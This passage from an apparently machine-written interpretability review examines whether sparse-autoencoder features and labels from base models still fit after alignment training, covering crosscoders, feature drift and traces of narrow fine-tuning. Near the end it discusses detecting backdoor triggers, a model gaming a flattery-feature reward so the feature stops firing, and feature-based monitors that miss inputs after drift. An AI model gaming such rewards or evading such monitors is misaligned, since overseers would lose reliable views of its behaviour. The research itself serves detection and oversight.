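Gemma's SAE has no such limit, and there the two measures that shifted most moved away from narrowing. L0 rose by about 7%, so the average feature fired on about 7% more tokens, and firing was spread slightly more evenly over the features. However, the co-activation graph became more concentrated, with the share of its weight going to the top 1% of features rising from 34.7% to about 41%. Both can happen because the graph also reflects how strongly features fire, so a few strong features can gain weight while many others fire more often.

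Both Gemma results come from a single trained model, with no repeated runs for comparison. The instruction-tuned model was also trained with a chat template, a set of markers around each message, but the researchers gave it plain text. Some of the shift in both results could come from this unfamiliar format rather than from a lasting change in the model's features.

The Gini coefficient could stay exactly the same even if individual features changed. Suppose one feature goes from firing on 2% of tokens to 1%, and another goes from 1% to 2%. The first has become narrower and the second broader, but the set of firing rates is the same, so its Gini coefficient is too. In the distillation experiments of Yu and colleagues, a few features changed in opposite directions like this.

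### Preference training in Tulu 3

The Qwen measurements of narrowing cover SFT and GRPO but not DPO. The closest evidence on DPO comes from the published Tulu 3 models, which start from Llama-3.1-8B. Their DPO stage changed all the weights and used 271,000 pairs of answers, compared with 398 in the Qwen experiment.

At this scale, DPO changed the co-activation graph much more. The distance from the base to the SFT model was 0.331, and the distance from the SFT to the DPO model was 0.204. Two models trained from the DPO model with reinforcement learning were 0.042 and 0.094 away from it and 0.097 from each other. That last distance is the only available estimate of variation between runs, but the two runs used different algorithms. With only two runs, the p-value could not have been below 1/3 in any case.

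The measures of narrowing still barely moved. From the base model to the end of the series, L0 fell by 0.6%, a change toward narrowing, but the Gini coefficient for firing frequency fell by 0.9%, a change away from it. These figures combine the effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so narrowing from DPO could have cancelled out broadening from SFT.

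## Whether interpretability tools built for the base model still work after alignment training

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and labelling its features is expensive, so people who interpret language models would like to keep using a base model's SAE after alignment training. Suppose one of its features is labelled "requests for medical advice". After alignment training, the SAE may no longer reconstruct the model's activations accurately, which puts all its labels in doubt. It may still reconstruct them well while the medical feature fires on different requests, which makes that label wrong. Or the model may have gained a feature that the SAE lacks. Only the second case is a change in a feature's selectivity, but the other two can look much like it.

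### Reconstructing the aligned model's activations

The first results, in 2024, were encouraging. Researchers replaced the activations at a middle layer of the chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. A dictionary trained on the base model raised the prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.80, while one trained on the chat version raised it to 1.78. However, the base dictionary left 39% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat dictionary.

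These figures leave out fewer than 1% of tokens, mainly line breaks and the start-of-text marker, where activations are extremely large. The base dictionary failed badly on these tokens, but training it on 5 million more tokens largely fixed this, compared with the 800 million needed to train a new dictionary. In the first version of Gemma 2B, the dictionary did not transfer at all, probably because chat training had changed that model's weights far more than usual.

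The base dictionary also activated 126 features per token in the chat version of Mistral and only 95 in the base model, so the average feature fired on a third more tokens. A poor fit can't fully explain this gap, since the dictionary trained on the chat version showed a similar one, with 101 features in the chat version and 72 in the base model. The features may have broadened, or activations may be larger in the chat version, as Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2. Larger activations push more features above zero even if each feature still responds best to the same inputs.

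*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests at three depths in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, separating the effect of the text from the effect of the training. Switching the base model's input from pretraining text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Much of the misfit therefore comes from the change in text, because the dictionaries were trained on pretraining data.

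The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little when transferred to the chat models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones despite being trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the real gap may be larger. The chat models had gone through several stages of post-training, so these results can't isolate the effect of preference training.

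### Features that fire on different inputs

Even when a dictionary reconstructs both models' activations well, it may use different features for each. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through base and chat models and selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. Their dictionaries keep 100 features per token, so the models shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

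One study concludes that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire instead of creating new ones. Its case study found features in a dictionary built for the base model that respond to harmful requests mainly in the chat model and help control its refusals.

The overlap is low partly because of how the tokens were chosen, and the figures don't cover the other 83% to 87% of tokens. A TopK dictionary also drops a feature when it slips from 100th place to 101st, so small changes in activation strength can replace many of the weaker features.

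Feature activations can change substantially even when the model's underlying activations change little. Chopra fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks separately, then compared each new model with the original on fresh examples of its task. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on 2,000 examples of this task, the model's activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the feature activations had a similarity of 0.557. More than half of the drop in feature similarity happened within the first 400 examples. Earlier layers changed less, with a feature similarity of 0.874 at layer 7.

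A component shared by all inputs could explain the difference between 0.960 and 0.557. Suppose an input produces activations of (10, 1, 0) before training and (10, 0, 1) afterwards. Their cosine similarity is 0.99. If every input produces the 10, the dictionary can subtract it as a constant, which leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0. A high similarity between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that the old labels still fit.

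Chopra's measure doesn't show whether features became narrower or broader. It also falls if a feature keeps firing on the same inputs but with different strength. The test examples came from the task the model had just been trained on, so the features may have changed less on other text.

A probe can also fail simply because alignment training shifts all its scores. Suppose a linear probe scores harmful requests between 1 and 3 and harmless ones between −3 and −1, with a threshold of 0. If DPO adds an offset like the one Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, every score might fall by 3.5. Harmful requests would then score between −2.5 and −0.5, so the probe would miss all of them, although a threshold of −3.5 would still separate the two groups. Sinha and colleagues trained new probes after each of their six methods, so their accuracies don't show whether a probe trained on the base model would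 have kept working.

### Features that seem to be new

Minder and colleagues explain why the L1 penalty in the original crosscoders can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to the chat model alone. The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of its two decoder norms. Take a feature with an activation of 1. Let c be its true contribution to one model's activations, and s the contribution that the crosscoder learns. In a simplified version with only this feature, the crosscoder minimises

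(c − s)² + μs

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at s = c − μ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With μ at 0.6, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.7, and a contribution of 0.3 in the base model disappears. The crosscoder then treats the feature as chat-only, even though the base model has it at almost a third of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

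They call a second problem latent decoupling. Suppose a shared feature has an activation of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 for each model, so its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1), or 2. The crosscoder could replace it with two features that fire on the same inputs, one for each model. Each has a penalty of 1, for the same total of 2, and together they reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor the single shared feature.

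The correction is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, up to an average of k per input. This removes the pressure that pushed decoder norms towards zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because both parts would count towards the limit.

Minder and colleagues tested which chat-only features were real by measuring how much of each one was present in the base model. They removed the feature from the crosscoder's reconstruction, then found the multiple of it that best matched the part of the base model's activations left unexplained. Dividing this multiple by the one for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it. A second ratio, calculated from the reconstruction itself, catches shared features that the crosscoder has split in two.

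Both kinds of crosscoder had 73,728 features and were trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the checks. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled only 134, and most of those passed. The correction also revealed more real differences, since more of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest chat scores passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder.

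Some of the chat-specific features that remain are narrow and others are broad. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a prejudiced remark about French people, and another does the reverse. A third fires on both and on other sensitive messages. Other features fire on questions about the model's own feelings or on false statements by the user. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on chat template markers, so a test on plain text would miss much of what they do.

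These features also affect the model's output. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest chat scores and added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations, then fed the result into the chat model's later layers. This halved the difference from the chat model's normal predictions over the first few tokens of a reply. Adding the less chat-specific half instead reduced the difference by only 6%.

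Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of features, with one feature from each model, that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, as expected if a feature had kept its direction but changed its selectivity. But the BatchTopK crosscoder contained no such pairs, so the pairs in the L1 crosscoder are uncertain evidence of a change in the model.

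Crosscoders can also wrongly class features as shared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models they had trained separately. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though each one's two decoder directions were almost unrelated. This is less likely when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, but it can't be ruled out from the decoder norms alone. In Gemma 2, 61% of the shared BatchTopK features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions, and the other 39% differed more.

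### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studies how training on a single topic biases a model's activations on unrelated text, using 33 models. Some had learned false facts from invented documents about baking, for example, and others had learned to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and the original model it was finetuned from, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

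These average activation differences revealed the training topic. Adding one to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation made the model write text that resembled its training data. An AI agent that received these results and could send up to five prompts to the models identified the general topic for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

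The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always favoring baking. Removing the constant difference made three models worse at predicting their training material, as expected, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

Such an offset can make a feature look broader. If it raises the activation of a baking feature on every text, the feature may start to fire on a gardening column. The label "baking" then fits a smaller share of the texts that activate the feature, even though the model has learned nothing about gardening.

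Mixing ordinary pretraining text into narrow fine-tuning removes most of the trace it leaves in activations on unrelated text, because a constant bias towards the training topic, such as baking, now makes the model worse on many of its training examples. One pretraining text for every ten training documents clearly reduced the trace. With two pretraining texts for every training document, adding the average activation difference to the models' activations had almost no effect on what they wrote. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so narrowly trained models are a poor guide to how alignment training affects activations on unrelated text.

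Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow training, because features that help to reconstruct both models take up most of the available places. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder to deal with this. It sets aside a fifth of its dictionary for shared features and adds a term to the loss:

‖Δ − (W₁ − W₀)z‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, W₁ and W₀ are the decoders for the two models, and z contains the activations of the non-shared features. Only non-shared features can reduce this term, so the crosscoder has to use them to account for what changed. The training text also includes answers written by each model, which makes the differences between them more apparent.

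Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly trained models. For each, they examined the three non-shared features with the highest decoder-norm share for the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if strengthening or weakening one of these features changed the trained behaviour and the texts that activated the feature fitted that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and by their count a plain BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four.

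In a control with two identical copies of a model, the decoder-norm shares of the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't produce false differences when the models are identical. A stricter control would use two training runs that differ only in their seed. In several cases, strengthening a high-share feature also produced the trained behaviour in the original model, so a high share doesn't prove that the original model didn't use that direction.

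### Changes that come from the dictionary

Training a new dictionary on the aligned model avoids a poor fit, but the new dictionary will differ from the old one even if the model hasn't changed. EleutherAI, a research group, trained pairs of SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The SAEs in each pair saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. The researchers matched the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. The matches fell into two groups, one close and one poor.

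If two dictionaries share only 30% of their features, the overlap Chen and colleagues cite, 70% would seem new even without alignment training. Comparing the regions of activation space that Gerasimov and colleagues found to recur may be safer than comparing individual features. Even with a fixed dictionary, a change in feature activations doesn't necessarily mean that the labelled concepts have changed, since random directions worked as well as a trained SAE in Chen and colleagues' test.

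The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on interpretability, describes a compromise in which researchers continue training the base model's dictionary on the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning data, or both. They can then track each feature across versions of the dictionary and separate the effects of the new model from those of the new data. They still need to recheck the label of any feature whose direction has changed.

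### Using features to inspect and steer training

Developers can also use a dictionary before preference training begins, while its labels still fit the model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compare feature activations on the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset. Features that differ reliably between the two suggest what a model will learn from the data, including behavior nobody meant to reward, such as flattery. Using this method, they found that training on Dolci, a public preference dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak than it was after supervised fine-tuning.

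To keep a model from learning an unwanted concept, developers can remove the examples that teach it, add a prompt that asks for it during training, push the model's activations towards it during training, or subtract it from the reward. If the prompt already elicits the unwanted trait, training is less likely to make that trait the model's default behaviour, and developers remove the prompt afterwards.

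Subtracting a concept from the reward uses the formula

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s is a score for the concept, such as a feature's activation, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a flattery score of 1.5, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.8 and a score of 0.2. The original reward favours the flattering answer. With λ at 0.5, the rewards become 1.25 and 1.7, so the plain answer wins. If the flattery feature also responds to ordinary politeness, the correction will discourage that too.

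To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The methods generally reduced the traits substantially, but removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer.

Some of these methods work only if a feature keeps its meaning while the model changes. If developers read the flattery score from the model being trained, the model could earn a higher reward by flattering in a way that no longer activates the feature. Reading the score from a frozen copy of the model would prevent this shift in the feature's meaning.

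### Checking whether a label still fits

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses precision and recall for single features. The same measures can check how well a feature matches its label. Precision is the share of the feature's activating passages that fit the label, and recall is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature.

The first step is to run the same passages through the base and aligned models and reconstruct both sets of activations with the dictionary trained on the base model. If the reconstruction is much worse for the aligned model, precision and recall will be hard to interpret. The passages should include both plain text and chat-formatted conversations, with results reported separately, because the type of text alone affects how well the dictionary works.

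Next, people who haven't seen the feature's activations mark the passages that fit the label. The sample should include near misses. Minder and colleagues, for example, test feature descriptions on passages that are similar in meaning to the activating ones but don't activate the feature, which is a harder test than random passages.

The researchers then use the base model to set the activation threshold above which the feature counts as active, and keep that threshold for the aligned model. A poorly chosen threshold can distort the results. Kumar looked for a feature that detects a hidden trigger in a small model, and counted each feature as active on the 5% of test samples where its activation was highest, which was 125 of 2,500. But 500 samples contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 0.25. The best features in dictionaries trained on the difference between the two models' activations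 reached that limit with a precision of 1, so a lower threshold may have given them higher recall.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages are requests for medical advice. Here are invented results for a feature with that label, with three possible outcomes of alignment training:

| | Passages that activate the feature | Of these, medical requests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
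| Aligned model, feature narrower | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Aligned model, feature broader | 400 | 190 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Aligned model, feature moved | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the feature becomes narrower, the label describes its activations better, but a monitor that relies on it will miss more than half of the medical requests. If it becomes broader, the monitor will catch nearly all of them but raise many false alarms. If it moves, the label is wrong for 70% of the passages that activate it, but its firing frequency and the Gini coefficient don't reveal the change because it fires as often as before.

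A feature that has only become weaker can look narrower, because fewer passages reach the old threshold. If a lower threshold brings precision and recall back to 0.80, the feature still separates medical requests from other text as well as before, and the monitor only needs the new threshold. If no threshold does, the next step is to repeat the measurement on several models trained with different seeds to see whether the change exceeds chance variation.
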